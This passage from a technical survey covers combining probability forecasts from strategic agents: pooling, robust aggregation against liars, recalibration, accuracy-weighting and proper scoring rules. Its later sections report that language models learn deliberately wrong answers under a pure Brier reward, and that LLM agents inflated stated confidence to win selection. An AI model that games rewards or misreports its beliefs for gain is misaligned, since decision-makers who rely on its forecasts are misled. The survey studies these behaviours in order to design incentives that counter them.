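Log-odds pooling averages the agents' log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. It gives more weight to confident reports than a plain average does. For reports of 1% and 50%, the plain average is 25.5%, while log-odds pooling gives about 9%.

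Log-odds are useful here because independent evidence adds up on that scale. By Bayes' rule, an honest agent's log-odds equal the base rate's log-odds plus a term for the agent's own evidence. If the agents' evidence is independent given the outcome, the right answer is the base rate's log-odds plus the sum of those terms. Averaging the agents' log-odds adds only the mean of the terms, so the result is also too close to the base rate.

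*Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the base rate of rain is 30% and two agents with independent evidence each report 50%. In log-odds, 30% is −0.847 and 50% is 0, so each agent's evidence adds 0.847. Adding both agents' evidence to the base rate gives log-odds of +0.847, or 70%. A plain average and a log-odds pool of the two reports both give 50%.

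Extremizing corrects for this by multiplying the pooled evidence by a factor greater than 1. The right factor depends on how much of their evidence the agents share. It is 1 if they all saw the same thing and n, the number of agents, if their evidence is independent. When the evidence is normally distributed with the same variance under either outcome and pairwise correlation ρ given the outcome, the right factor is the effective number of agents, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). For ten agents with a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.8, so anyone who treated them as independent and used 10 would be far too confident.

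A common shortcut multiplies the pooled log-odds directly, which pushes the forecast away from 50% instead of away from the base rate. This has no effect in the example above, where the pooled forecast is exactly 50% but should be 70%. Ranjan and Gneiting's beta-transformed pool, described in *Forecast combinations* (2022), is more flexible. It passes the plain average through a curve that the forecaster fits to past outcomes. The symmetric version moves averages further from 50%, but the asymmetric version can also move an average of exactly 50%.

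Earlier studies cited by Guo, Hartline and colleagues found that extremizing often improves the average of human forecasts. It is riskier with strategic agents, because it multiplies any shared bias along with the evidence. Suppose all the agents believe 60%, and doubling the log-odds is right for honest reports, so the correct aggregate is 69%. If every agent adds 1 to its log-odds, each reports 80%, and extremizing turns this into 94%, which doubles the bias in log-odds from 1 to 2.

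If each agent has already exaggerated by doubling its log-odds, a plain log-odds pool gives the correct 69%, and extremizing by a factor of 2 would overshoot to 84%. If a decision-maker can't tell whether pooling has made the forecast underconfident or the agents have exaggerated, they can choose the factor only by fitting it to past outcomes.

### The price of not knowing how evidence overlaps

Theorists have worked out how well a decision-maker can do without knowing how the agents' information overlaps. They judge a rule by its worst-case regret, where regret is the amount by which the rule's expected Brier score exceeds that of someone who sees all the agents' information and knows how it arises.

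With no restrictions, the worst case for two honest experts is as bad as having no experts. In an example equivalent to one from Arieli and colleagues, each expert sees one of two fair coins, and the event is that the coins differ. Each expert reports 50%, although together they know the answer. No rule can do better than to return 50%, which gives a regret of 0.25.

If one expert knows everything the other knows, but the decision-maker doesn't know which expert that is, the best rule for combining their reports has a worst-case regret of 0.0225, compared with 0.0625 for a plain average. The average does worst when one expert knows nothing and says 50% while the other knows the answer, because it is then always 25 percentage points off.

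Arieli and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.0225 when two experts' evidence is independent given the outcome. They also proposed a rule with a regret of 0.0260, which uses the average of the two reports as an estimate of the base rate and then applies Bayes' rule. Guo, Hartline and colleagues reduced this to 0.0226 with a rule computed by algorithm. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, reached just under 0.0226 with a simple log-odds formula, so there is little room for improvement with two experts. A regret of 0.0225 corresponds to a typical error of 15 points, which is a useful benchmark for the results below because these experts are unbiased.

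Adding more experts does not improve the guarantee. Arieli and colleagues found that worst-case regret approaches 0.25 as the number of experts with independent evidence grows, if the decision-maker doesn't know the base rate. If ten such experts each report 50%, the event is almost certain when the base rate is 30% and almost impossible when it is 70%. Someone who knows the base rate can combine independent evidence perfectly, so looking it up may help more than adding another dozen agents.

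### A lying minority

Suppose five honest agents report 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, and four liars who want a high aggregate all report 0.99. The honest reports average 0.30.

| Rule | Aggregate |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.61 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.83 |
| Mean without the two highest and two lowest reports | 0.61 |
| Mean without the three highest and three lowest | 0.58 |
| Median | 0.40 |

Log-odds pooling does worst because it gives extra weight to extreme reports. A single report of exactly 100% would move the pooled estimate to 100% unless another agent reported 0%. Trimming barely helps until it removes as many reports from each end as there are liars. Trimming four from each end leaves only the median.

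As long as liars are a minority, the median stays within the range of the honest reports. But four liars among nine agents can push it to the edge of that range, which matters more when the honest agents disagree widely. If their reports ran from 0.05 to 0.95, the median would be 0.95. The liars can also do this without reporting extreme values. If all four reported 0.45, the median would still be 0.40, and a search for outliers would find nothing.

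When nobody lies and there are many agents with independent, normally distributed errors, the median's variance is about 57% higher than the mean's. The median also doesn't protect against a bias that most agents share. If everyone reports ten points too high, the median will also be ten points too high.

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) shows when trimming is the best possible defence. In its main model, agents give yes-or-no reports. The honest agents are equally accurate, but the decision-maker doesn't know how their errors are correlated. The liars know the truth and everyone else's report, and they coordinate. The benchmark is a decision-maker who sees only the honest reports and knows how they arise.

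When the loss is the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, the best rule is the truncated mean, which drops the k highest and k lowest reports, where k is the number of liars. This holds only while the liars' share is below a limit that depends on the honest agents' accuracy. If the event has an even chance and honest agents are right 80% of the time, the limit is 37.5% by Guo and Kong's formulas. The worst-case regret is then 0.20 with no liars, 0.27 with 20% liars, and 0.50 at the limit, which is no better than giving the same answer to every question. If honest agents are right only 60% of the time, the limit is about 17%, so the truncated mean can stop being the best rule even when most agents are honest.

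The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so the best rule under it gives less extreme probabilities. In the example with 80% accuracy and 20% liars, they stay between 27% and 73%. The rule's worst-case regret is 0.196, modestly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. To use this rule, the decision-maker must know the base rate and the honest agents' accuracy. Guo and Kong prove that if either is unknown, the best guarantee comes from always saying 50%, even if nobody lies.

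Their result for agents who report probabilities is worse still. Suppose one honest agent knows the answer and says 0% or 100%, and the other honest agents know nothing and say 50%. One liar who reports the opposite of the informed agent defeats every rule, because the decision-maker always sees one report of 0%, one of 100% and the rest at 50%, and learns nothing. Trimming would discard both the liar and the informed agent. I think the central weakness of robust rules for forecasting is that they treat disagreement with the majority as a sign of lying, when the agent who disagrees may know more.

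These are worst cases, and simple methods can do much better in ordinary ones. Guo and Kong trained 100 image classifiers on different samples of the same data and added liars that always contradicted the honest majority. Averaging got much worse as the number of liars grew, while majority voting stayed close to their optimal rule. When a small number of liars answered at random, averaging even beat the optimal rule, which was too cautious. Trimming and voting suit this setting because the classifiers were accurate and had similar information.

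### When liars are the majority

If most agents lie, no rule that uses only the reports can be reliable, because the liars can imitate a larger group of honest agents. A few answers that the decision-maker has checked can help tell the two groups apart. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016), Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar studied workers who rate the quality of items, when only an unknown fraction of them, possibly well under half, is reliable and the rest may collude. According to Guo and Kong's summary, a manager can identify almost all the good items by checking some of them, and the number of checks needed does not grow with the number of workers.

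A simplified case shows why so few checks suffice. Suppose nine agents answer hundreds of yes-or-no questions in three blocs of three, and the members of each bloc all give the same answers. One bloc is honest and right 80% of the time. The other two lie, and each is right half the time. The reports alone don't reveal which bloc is honest. If the decision-maker checks 30 questions at random, a given lying bloc has about a 1% chance of scoring at least as well as the honest one. The chance is the same with three thousand agents in each bloc, because the decision-maker is still choosing between three sets of answers.

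Liars can respond to checks by telling the truth on most questions. If they lie on only 5% of them, 30 random checks will miss the lies about a fifth of the time and will usually catch just one or two. The checked questions therefore have to include some in which the agents have a stake, and the agents must not be able to tell which questions are checked.

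## Correcting agents by their track record

A decision-maker who knows how an agent's past reports turned out can correct its next report without knowing why the agent misreports. The correction works well when the agent misreports in a consistent way, and much less well when the agent adapts to the correction.

### Recalibration

To recalibrate an agent, the decision-maker groups its past reports by value, finds how often the events in each group happened, and replaces each new report with the frequency for its group. If it rained on 40% of the days for which an agent forecast 70%, the decision-maker replaces the agent's next forecast of 70% with 40%.

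In the running example, recalibration turns the inflated agent's reports of about 40% and 80% back into its beliefs of 20% and 60%, even if the decision-maker does not know that the agent adds 1 to its log-odds. It still turns the constant report of 60% into 40%. Recalibration can undo any one-to-one distortion, but it cannot separate beliefs that the agent reported as the same number.

When reports take many different values, few values repeat often enough to give a reliable frequency. Histogram binning therefore divides the range from 0% to 100% into intervals and treats all reports in an interval as equal. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) describes intervals of equal width and intervals that contain equal numbers of past reports. Wider intervals contain more outcomes but merge reports that meant different things.

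Isotonic regression uses the data to determine the intervals. It assumes that higher scores should go with more likely events, as *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) puts it. Whenever a report value has a higher event frequency than the next value up, the method merges the two. Suppose an agent reports 30%, 40% and 50% ten times each, and the events happen 2, 5 and 3 times. The frequencies are 20%, 50% and 30%. The last two are out of order, so the method merges those groups, which have a combined frequency of 40%. A report of 30% then becomes 20%, and reports of 40% and 50% both become 40%.

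Platt scaling, which some forecasting systems built on language models use, fits a curve with only two parameters:

log-odds of the event = a + b × (log-odds of the report)

For the inflated agent, a is −1 and b is 1. For an agent that doubles its log-odds, a is 0 and b is ½. Estimating two parameters takes little data, but if the distortion has a different shape, more data will not make the curve fit.

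The choice of method matters when an agent reports the opposite of its belief, saying 80% when it believes 20% and 40% when it believes 60%. Binning corrects both reports, as does Platt scaling with a slope b of −1. Because the observed frequency falls as the report rises, isotonic regression merges the two groups and returns 40% for both.

*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression has no calibration error on the data used to fit it, but this doesn't show that it will be accurate on new reports. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that the error on new reports also goes to zero as the number of past outcomes, n, grows, at a rate of about n^(−1/6) or better. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving that bound requires 64 times as many outcomes. Platt scaling has no comparable guarantee for arbitrary distortions.

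### Data and stability

Correcting a large bias takes little data. A frequency f estimated from n outcomes has a variance of f(1 − f)/n, which adds to the expected Brier score. For the inflated agent, f(1 − f) averages 0.20 and the miscalibration is 0.042, so recalibration starts to improve the score after about five outcomes for each report value. A two-percentage-point bias near 50% adds only 0.0004 to the score, so correcting it does more harm than good until each value has over 600 outcomes.

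The distortion must also stay the same. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* assumes that the past reports and outcomes come from the same distribution as the new ones. If the agent that inflated its reports becomes honest and the decision-maker keeps subtracting 1 from its log-odds, its reports of 20% and 60% are lowered to 8% and 36%.

Foster and Hart proved that a decision-maker can recalibrate as outcomes arrive, without assuming stability. Their procedure replaces each report with the event's frequency on all previous occasions when the agent gave that report. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the agent's miscalibration, even if an adversary chooses the reports and outcomes. *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability* (2023) extends online recalibration to every strictly proper scoring rule. It uses a stricter measure of calibration but a less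 demanding standard of accuracy.

The guarantee is limited because it is relative to the best single label for each report value over the whole period. Suppose an agent says "60%" when it believes 60% in the first half of the period, but says "60%" when it believes 20% in the second half. The best single label is 40%, and the procedure is not guaranteed to do better than that label. A decision-maker who uses only recent outcomes will notice the change sooner, but each frequency will be noisier.

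The same procedure can combine agents, because the groups can be any categories, including combinations of reports. In the rain example of Guo and colleagues, giving each combination of the two experts' forecasts its own label achieves the best possible score of 0.148, even if the decision-maker doesn't know how the experts' information overlaps. But this is practical only for a few agents, because ten agents that round to the nearest 10% can produce 26 billion combinations, almost none of which will ever repeat.

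### When the agent anticipates the correction

An agent that expects a correction may choose its reports accordingly. Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, sets out a model of this by the accounting researchers Fischer and Verrecchia (2000). A manager privately observes a firm's earnings e and reports r = e + b, where b is the bias. Investors then set the share price P to their best estimate of the firm's value v. The manager's payoff is

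xP − cb²/2

where x is how much the manager gains from a higher price and c is the cost of biasing the report. Investors know c but may not know x. In equilibrium the price is βr + α, where β is how strongly it responds to the report, and the manager's bias is (β/c)x.

If investors know x, they can calculate the bias and subtract it, so the report loses no information. The manager then bears the cost of the bias and gains nothing from it, but inflates anyway because investors would subtract the expected inflation from an honest report too.

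If x varies and only the manager knows it, investors can subtract only the average bias. The rest acts as noise, and the price responds less to the report:

β = var(v) / (var(v) + var(e − v) + (β/c)² var(x))

Suppose earnings reveal the firm's value exactly, and var(v) and c are both 1. The formula becomes β³var(x) + β = 1, and a share 1 − β of the uncertainty about v remains after investors see the price.

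| Variance of the manager's motive | Response to the report (β) | Uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 61% |

The loss grows slowly because a manager has less reason to bias a report that investors partly ignore. For the same reason, investors would learn more if they could commit in advance to giving the report less weight than will seem best once they have it. With a motive variance of 1, fixing β at 0.59 instead of 0.68 would reduce the remaining uncertainty from 32% to 29%. Frankel and Kartik discuss this "flattening" in *Improving Information* and note that it is unnecessary if the equilibrium already reveals everything. In practice, a decision-maker would have to stick to the announced rule even when the reports in hand seem to deserve more weight.

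Higher stakes make the problem worse. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) found that as the reward for a higher signal grows, signals reveal more about who is good at gaming them and less about what observers want to know. It also found that showing the signals to more observers can make the signals less informative to those who could already see them. A forecasting agent's reports may therefore become less reliable as more decisions depend on them.

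Pooling agents' reports reduces the noise from unknown motives only if the motives are independent, which is unlikely if one operator runs all the agents. A track record can reveal a motive that stays constant, but not one that changes from question to question.

An agent can also withhold information while remaining perfectly calibrated. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) studied an expert who faces a heavy penalty for failing a calibration test and whose payoff depends on what the decision-maker does. They proved that the expert can give the same forecast on occasions with different true probabilities, as long as the forecast equals the average of those probabilities. In their weather example, the true chance of rain is always 80% or 20%, but an expert who forecasts 60% and 40% can also pass the test.

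Suppose the agent in the running example gains whenever the decision-maker acts, and the decision-maker acts on any forecast of at least 50%. If the agent reports honestly, the decision-maker acts on half the questions. Now suppose the agent reports 50% on all the questions where it believes 60% and on a third of those where it believes 20%. The event happens on half of the questions where it reports 50%, and the decision-maker acts on two-thirds of all questions. Resolution falls from 0.04 to 0.02. If acting gains 1 when the event happens and loses 1 when it does not, the decision-maker's average gain falls from 0.1 per question to zero. Recalibration cannot help because each reported probability already matches how often the event happens.

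Jain and Perchet also considered a decision-maker who ignores calibration and learns from experience which actions work well. If the decision-maker uses any of a common class of learning methods, the expert can do at least as well as under the calibration test, and sometimes better.

### Lies on a few questions

Suppose an agent reports a 10% chance on each of 1,000 questions. It is honest on 980 of them, where the true chance is 10%. On the other 20, the true chance is 60%, and the agent lies because it has a stake in the answer. About 98 events happen among the honest reports and 12 among the lies, for a total of 110, or 11% of the questions.

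An ordinary calibration test would not detect these lies. The standard error of a 10% frequency over 1,000 questions is 0.95 percentage points, so a one-point gap is well within chance. The gap would not reach two standard errors until the agent had made about 3,600 reports of 10%. The Brier score would not reveal the lies either, because they raise it by only 0.005, which is also less than its standard error. Recalibration would change the agent's "10%" to 11%, which is still 49 points too low on the questions where it lies.

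A conditional calibration check tests the same reports within narrower groups, such as questions on one topic or questions where a particular company stands to gain. If a group contained exactly the 20 lies, it would have about 12 events, compared with about 2 for an honest agent. The chance of 12 or more events at a true rate of 10% is below one in ten million. If the lies are in a group of 100 questions, the decision-maker sees about 20 events instead of 10, an excess of more than three standard errors. In a group of 300, the excess is under two standard errors, which is weak evidence.

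The decision-maker therefore has to guess roughly where the agent would lie. Trying many groupings produces false alarms. Among 50 groups, an honest agent will be off by two standard errors in about two of them. An agent that knows the groups can also spread its lies thinly across them. Groups based on who benefits are harder to evade, because the agent has to lie where it has a stake. The decision-maker can also group questions by other agents' reports. If most other agents report 60% wherever this agent's "10%" is a lie, checking the questions where they disagree will expose it, unless the other agents lack the information or collude.

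A random audit of 50 of the 1,000 questions has a 36% chance of missing all 20 lies. Even if it includes one, the outcome is only weak evidence of lying, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Auditors learn more if they also examine the evidence the agent had, because a report of 10% despite strong contrary evidence is suspicious whatever the outcome.

None of these checks works directly on questions that never resolve, and sometimes the report itself prevents a question from resolving. An agent that wants a lender to reject an applicant can report a 90% chance of default. If the lender then rejects the applicant, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The lender can approve a small random share of applicants whatever the agent reports, and so observe whether they repay, at the cost of some bad loans. But a government cannot randomize its response to a possible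 war, and a forecast about the next century will not resolve in time to be useful. For such questions, the decision-maker has only the agent's record on other questions, which may not be a good guide to its reports on these.

### Weighting agents by past accuracy

A decision-maker can give more weight to the agents that have been more accurate, instead of correcting each agent. In the multiplicative-weights update, all agents start with equal weights. After each outcome, the decision-maker multiplies each agent's weight by 1 − η × loss, where the loss can be the squared error and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning, then divides the weights by their total so they sum to 1. The decision-maker then either averages the reports using these weights or picks one agent at random, using the weights as probabilities. Hedge, a close variant, multiplies by e^(−η × loss) instead.

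Suppose the pool consists of the honest agent, the inflated agent and the agent that always says 60%, with average losses of 0.20, 0.242 and 0.28. With η at 0.5, Hedge would typically give them weights of about 87%, 11% and 2% after 100 questions. If the decision-maker recalibrates the reports first, the inflated agent gets the same weight as the honest one.

The usual guarantee bounds regret, which is the decision-maker's total loss minus that of the agent with the best record in hindsight. With K agents, T questions and losses between 0 and 1, the regret of multiplicative weights is at most 2√(T ln K) for a suitable η, even if an adversary chooses the reports and outcomes. The bound per question approaches zero, but slowly. With ten agents it is 0.096 over 1,000 questions, which is more than the whole gap between the honest agent and the one that always says 60%, and 0.030 over 10,000 questions.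 For squared error, Hedge has a much smaller bound if it averages the reports. With η at 0.5, its total regret is at most 2 ln K, or 4.6 for ten agents, however many questions there are.

Matching the best agent is a modest goal. If every agent's forecasts are ten points too high, matching the best one leaves that error in place. In the rain example, matching the better expert gives up whatever combining the two forecasts would add. The benchmark is also a single agent's performance over all questions, so an agent that is excellent on one topic and poor on the rest may end up with little weight even on that topic. The selective liar's 20 lies add only about 5 to its total loss over 1,000 questions. If its loss is lower than a rival's by slightly more than 0.005 per question on the other 980, it will have more weight than the rival when it lies.

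### Agents that want more weight

Weighting by accuracy creates a new motive to misreport. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a contest to forecast a single event that has a true chance of 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%, and the forecaster with the lowest squared error wins. Alice is the best forecaster but can't win, because Bob is closest if the event happens and Charlie is closest if it doesn't. She would win half the time if she reported 0% or 100%. The winner of a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle admitted to skewing predictions this way. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) argues that published ratings may similarly tempt pollsters to report more extreme numbers.

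Multiplicative weights reduce this temptation but do not remove it. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where one agent believes an event has a 50% chance and all the others report 0%. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so each unit of weight the agent keeps becomes a larger share of the total. The agent therefore cares more about being right if the event happens, and does best to report more than 50%. With three agents and η at 0.5, its best report is about 53%, which raises its expected share of the weight only from 38.55% to 38.57% compared with reporting honestly.

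Freeman and colleagues remove the incentive by changing the update. Their Weighted-Score Update multiplies each agent's weight by

1 − η × (the agent's loss − the weighted average loss)

The weights then sum to 1 without any division, so an agent's next weight is a linear function of its own loss. If the loss is a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, the agent maximizes its expected weight by reporting its belief.

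The regret bound is again 2√(T ln K). The proof starts from the best agent's final weight, which is 1/K times the product of its multipliers and cannot exceed 1. Taking logarithms and using ln(1 − z) ≥ −z − z² for z up to ½ shows that the regret is at most (ln K)/η + ηT. Setting η to √((ln K)/T) gives the bound.

Freeman and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of 267 American football games from a contest on the website FiveThirtyEight. It performed almost identically to multiplicative weights when both received the same reports, but Hedge did better than both. It was not known whether a truthful method could match Hedge's much better guarantee for squared error.

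The Weighted-Score Update is truthful only for short-sighted agents, which care only about their weight on the next question. An agent that plans further ahead can gain by misreporting, though only slightly in the examples Freeman and colleagues found. Frongillo and colleagues showed that ordinary multiplicative weights limit how far such agents misreport. If the learning rate η is below ¼, any report more than 4η from an agent's belief is strictly worse for it than some other report, whatever the other agents report and whichever future questions it cares about. With ten agents and 10,000 questions, their choice of η keeps reports within two percentage points of beliefs. For K agents and T questions, the regret relative to the best agent's beliefs is at most 2√(10T ln K), so agents cannot weaken the guarantee by misreporting.

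Frongillo and colleagues also applied multiplicative weights to contests that select one winner. They describe the number of questions this takes as optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant is large. Suppose there are 100 forecasters, and the organizer wants a 95% chance of choosing one whose mean squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's. If everyone is honest, 1,520 questions are enough. If forecasters are strategic, their method needs at most about 166,000. By their improved analysis, an exactly truthful lottery from earlier work needs at most about 444,000. Fewer questions may be enough in practice in all three cases.

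*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first method with vanishing regret per question that makes exact honesty the best policy for agents that plan ahead. Before each new question, the method runs a fresh lottery for every past question. Each lottery draws one agent at random and gives it a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × its loss on that question. The decision-maker then uses the agent with the fewest points.

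The drawback is that the regret bound grows with √(TK) log T, so it depends much more heavily on the number of agents, because each lottery uses only one agent's loss. Drawing penalty points for every agent separately would use more of the data, but Komiyama and colleagues proved that honest reporting would then not always be an agent's best strategy.

Their result also requires each agent to believe that questions, and its rivals' performance on them, are independent. Suppose an agent thinks that a rival who does badly on the first question will do badly on all of them. The agent can win only in that case, so it should choose its first report as if the rival had already done badly, even if it doesn't believe that. The independence assumption seems doubtful for language models, since a model's poor result on one question is often evidence about how it will do on similar ones.

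All three results assume that agents want weight for its own sake. An agent with an outside stake wants weight so that it can move the weighted average. Suppose an agent holds 40% of the weight in a pool of ten agents. On the one question it cares about, it believes the probability is 20% but reports 99%, which raises the weighted average by 32 percentage points. Under the Weighted-Score Update, with η set for 1,000 questions, the agent loses an expected 0.7 percentage points of weight by lying.

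## Paying agents for accuracy when outcomes are checked

If someone will later check the outcome, the decision-maker can pay an agent for accuracy, so that the honest report is the most profitable. Correcting reports after the fact, by contrast, leaves the agent's reason to misreport in place. Paying for accuracy works as intended when the agent cares only about the payment. It can fail when the agent also gains from the decision, competes for a prize, shares its earnings with other agents or can influence the event.

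### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Under a proper scoring rule, an agent maximizes its expected payment by reporting what it believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment.

Suppose an agent believes that an event has probability q, reports r, and receives η × (1 − squared error), where η sets the size of the payment. By the agent's own belief, the expected squared error is

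q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report, so the agent earns most by reporting q. A report that is d away from its belief costs it ηd², so a small lie costs almost nothing compared with a large one. With η at 1, shading a report by 20 points costs 0.04, while shading it by one point costs 0.0001.

Many other rules are strictly proper. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the actual outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers already use this rule to train language models to predict text. All these rules make honesty optimal, but they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an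 event with a true chance of 70%. The Brier score ranks a forecast of 51% above one of 90%, while the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, ranks the 90% forecast higher.

### What a payment means for a model

Because a language model has no use for money, its incentive is either a payoff that the prompt tells it to maximize or a reward during training. A payoff in the prompt works only if the model tries to maximize it and can figure out how. A training reward requires neither, but what the model learns may not carry over to questions unlike those it trained on.

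*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a training method in which the model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward.

The reward needs the extra point for a correct answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that the Brier score alone can reward deliberate mistakes. A model with a 60% chance of answering correctly has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it does its best and reports 60%. If it gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports 0%, it has no penalty. With the extra point, a model that is right with probability p and reports p has an expected reward of p², so improving its answer always increases its expected reward.

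The relative weight of the two parts also matters. If the Brier penalty counts double, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of −0.12 from an honest attempt, so it again does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer. Tan and colleagues found that models do learn to do this on some questions in practical datasets, and that rewards designed to prevent the behavior resist it. A model that forecasts outside events can't deliberately make itself wrong in this way unless it can influence those events.

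The timing of payment can also distort forecasts. Suppose a player leads a best-of-three match 1–0 and each remaining game is even. The player has a 75% chance of winning the match, including a 50% chance of winning it in the next game. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) derive a formula for the best report under the Brier score. By this formula, a forecaster who values a payment after the next game 20% more than one after the last game maximizes their expected payoff by reporting 77%. Hoga and Lehmann also found strong evidence of such overstatement in data from a human forecasting tournament.

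A developer can create the same bias, even in a model without such impatience, by training it on questions as they resolve. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve as "yes" in 2027, but usually cannot resolve as "no" until 2030. Early training data would then contain too many questions that resolved as "yes".

### How an outside stake defeats the score

Now suppose a coordinator uses only contributions whose stated confidence is above a cutoff, and that selection is worth b to the agent. An agent whose belief is d below the cutoff gains b by crossing it and loses ηd² of its accuracy payment. It therefore gains by misreporting whenever

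b > ηd²

With a benefit of 0.04 and η at 1, this applies to every agent whose belief is less than 20 points below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 60%, an agent that believes 45% loses 0.0225 by reporting 60% but gains 0.04, for a net gain of 0.0175. An agent that believes 35% would lose 0.0625, so it reports its true belief. A report of 60% could then mean any belief between 40% and 60%.

A larger accuracy payment narrows this band but never eliminates it. The band's width is √(b/η), so halving it requires four times the payment. Narrowing it to one percentage point would require η = 400, making the maximum accuracy payment 10,000 times the benefit it is meant to offset.

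A cutoff is a hard case because a tiny change in the report can bring the whole benefit. Suppose instead that each of n agents gains B for every unit by which the plain average rises. An agent that raises its report by d gains Bd/n and loses ηd², so its best shift is B/(2ηn). With B = 0.4, η = 1 and ten agents, each report is only two percentage points too high. But if the agents coordinate, each counts the gain to all ten, and the best shift is 20 percentage points.

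### Compensating an agent for its stake

A decision-maker who knows how much an agent stands to gain from a decision can cancel that gain by adjusting the agent's pay. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) describes a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a rented banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback for the rental. If the mayor deducts the kickback from the forecaster's fee whenever the ceremony moves indoors, the forecaster no longer cares where it takes place, and a strictly proper score makes honesty optimal again.

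Zhou and colleagues adapted this idea to their six language-model agents competing for two places. The agents were two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the main test used 200 web-search queries. Each agent's payment has several parts:

- **Compensation.** The coordinator deducts the benefit of being selected, so that selection in itself is worth nothing.
- **Accuracy payment from random audits.** The coordinator checks each contribution with a fixed probability ε, whatever the agent reported and whether or not it won a place. It pays the accuracy score only for checked contributions and divides it by ε. With an ε of 0.3, an agent receives 3.33 times the score 30% of the time, so its expected payment is the same as if the coordinator checked everything.
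- **Credit for a useful contribution.** A selected agent receives the value of its place if an audit finds the contribution relevant, also divided by ε.
- **Charge for displacing others.** A selected agent pays the amount by which its presence lowers the value that the other agents could have provided, according to their reports.

The last two parts work like an auction in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid. Suppose there is a single place worth 1, and the best rival reports a 60% chance of being relevant. An agent that takes the place pays 0.60 and expects a credit equal to its own chance of being relevant. An agent that believes its chance is 70% therefore expects to gain 0.10, while one that believes its chance is 50% expects to lose 0.10 and has no reason to exaggerate to get the place.

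Zhou and colleagues prove that each agent's unique best report is then the honest one, whatever the others report. The credit and the charge together give the agent an expected payoff equal to the total value of the selection, judged by its own belief and the others' reports, minus an amount it cannot affect. The coordinator chooses the selection with the highest total value according to the reports, so an honest report leads it to choose the selection the agent prefers. Several reports may produce the same selection, but the accuracy score makes the honest one strictly better than the rest. A misreport of size d lowers the agent's expected payoff by at least ηd².

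Compensation and the accuracy score are enough to produce this result. The displacement charge adds a margin of safety when agents miscalculate. If a place is worth 1, an agent that crosses a cutoff 10 points above its belief loses 0.11 with the charge, compared with 0.01 without it.

### How the models responded

The experiments treated each agent's initial confidence as its belief. Some agents had a calculator that listed the expected payoff of each permitted report but did not mark the best one.

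| Payoff | Calculator | Average distance from initial confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral instructions) | No | 0.185 | 0% |
| Selection benefit | No | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection benefit and Brier score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% |
| Selection benefit and Brier score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Brier score with compensation | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Full payment with displacement charge | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% |

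When agents had no calculator, adding a Brier score reduced the rise in their stated confidence from 0.218 to 0.070, but about half of the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

That reduction is weaker evidence for accuracy payments than it looks. Selection was worth 1 and η was 1, so by the formula above, crossing was profitable for any misreport smaller than 100 points. A self-interested agent that knew the cutoff would always have crossed. The models that held back were either bad at working out their interests or inclined to honesty for other reasons. When models were given the calculator along with the competing agents' reports, crossings rose to 75.3%. Models better at finding their best option may therefore be less honest under an uncompensated score.

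Compensation nearly eliminated the crossings, but Zhou and colleagues tested it only with the calculator, so the models could find the honest report by looking for the highest number in a table. The results show that models will follow an incentive they can see, but not whether they would work it out from a description of the rules. The measure of belief may also be unreliable. In the first row of the results table, asking the same model again with no payoff moved its answer by 18.5 points on average.

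The displacement charge reduced crossings from 2.1% to 0.8%, but it also made the coordinator's selection match the one implied by initial confidence less often, on 85.5% of queries instead of 92.5%. Its advantage was clearer in simulations where the researchers added random errors to the payoff calculations. In these simulations, the charge cut the share of reports that changed the selection from 18.6% to 11.2%. Compensation alone matched this only when the accuracy payment was roughly eight times as large.

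Rare audits keep the expected payment the same but make actual payments vary more. When the coordinator checked each contribution with 10% probability, the variance of payments was 15 to 30 times higher than with full checking, and it checked nothing in more than half of the rounds. An agent that dislikes risk may then prefer a different report, and for a model in training, the variance would add noise to the reward.

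### When the decision-maker does not know the stake

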